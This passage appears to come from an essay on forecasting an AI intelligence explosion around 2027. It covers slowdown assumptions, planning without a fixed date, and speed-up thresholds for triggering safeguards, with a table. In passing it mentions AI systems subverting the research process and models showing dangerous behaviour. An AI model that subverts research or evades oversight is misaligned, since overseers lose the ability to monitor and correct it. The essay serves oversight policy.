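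A two-week pause in AI development hardly affects a forecast measured in years, but a long one could make the forecast wrong even if its author understood the technology perfectly. Lifland and colleagues therefore say that their 2027 forecast, which is about what is technically feasible, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To predict what will happen, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown, which is connected to the estimate of what is feasible.

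If there were a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher is feasible by the end of 2027, and an unrelated 34% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the chance that it arrived by then would be 60% × 66%, or about 40%. But companies and governments are more likely to slow down when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. The pauses at OpenAI support this assumption, because they followed dangerous behaviour or capabilities in its newest models. If the chance of a slowdown were 50% when the system was feasible and 10% when it wasn't, it would still be 34% overall, but the chance of arrival would be only 30%.

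Calls to slow down are weaker evidence than pauses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei made his appeal while METR was working inside his company and finding that the company's progress had doubled. METR's investigation ended less than seven weeks after the appeal, so it could not show whether the appeal would have an effect.

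Conditional forecasts are harder to grade. If governments impose a two-year pause in early 2027, nobody will learn whether the AI Futures Project was right about that year. Its forecasters could also excuse a miss by calling a minor delay a substantial slowdown. They could prevent this by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as any agreement or order that stops the largest training runs for at least six months.

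The forecast may help to bring about the slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post that predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027. If the industry does pause, the explosion won't happen on time, and the forecast will look like a false alarm to anyone who forgets that it assumed no slowdown. Lambert thinks risk timelines that really are exaggerated do harm, and he recalls that earlier safety debates cast doubt over the future of open-source AI.

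### Acting without a date

People who disagree about the date can still agree on what to do. For example, a measure that prevents a loss of 100 if the event arrives within two years, and achieves nothing otherwise, is worth 29 under the first mixture and 21 under the second. Supporters of either mixture should pay 10 for it and refuse to pay 40. Their disagreement matters only if the price is between 21 and 29.

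Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later one. Securing the most capable models against theft is useful whether the arrival is early or late. A company that stopped all its long-term safety research to prepare for 2027 would be badly placed in 2035.

Planners can test a plan against several different futures. CFG, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios starting from 25 factors that might shape the outcome. Even with only two values each, 25 factors give more than 33 million combinations, so CFG had to choose a handful. Scenarios can expose a plan that works in only one future, but they don't show how likely that future is, so they complement a probability forecast but can't replace it.

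Governments and companies could also agree now on what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. Chan and colleagues suggest that better data would help policymakers match regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. The speed-up from AI is an obvious measurement to use, but the level that triggers action has to allow time for the response.

Suppose a safeguard must be ready by the time AI makes progress five times as fast as it otherwise would be. Define AI's benefit as the speed-up minus 1. METR's November figures are consistent with this benefit doubling every 3.3 or 7.4 months, depending on how much AI was already helping in May. The table shows the speed-up at which work on the safeguard would have to begin.

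| Time needed to prepare | If the benefit doubles every 3.3 months | If it doubles every 7.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 months | 1.03 | 1.4 |

The current estimate is about 1.7. Work that takes six months can still wait for a trigger, but work that takes a year is already late if growth is fast, and work that takes two years is late at either rate. A trigger at 1.03 would be useless because nobody can measure such a small effect. Triggers therefore suit measures that people can introduce quickly, such as restrictions on what AI agents may do without approval. Work on new laws, international agreements and inspector training has to start before the evidence is clear. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but most agreed that it was possible and justified preparation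 now.

A trigger also works only if someone outside the company can see the measurement. Toner and colleagues write that almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases, and that early transparency laws don't focus on it. They warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company.

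Voluntary reports can mislead even when they contain a company's own estimate. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, starting with four of their 14 indicators. One of the four tracks cases where AI systems subvert the research process.

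Confidential reporting would avoid giving competitors the "roadmap" that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish feared, but the public would have to trust whoever read the reports. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish argued that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as part of its commitment to slow AI development. If the evaluators can publish the speed-up without revealing its causes, governments could act on a trigger without learning how to build the technology.
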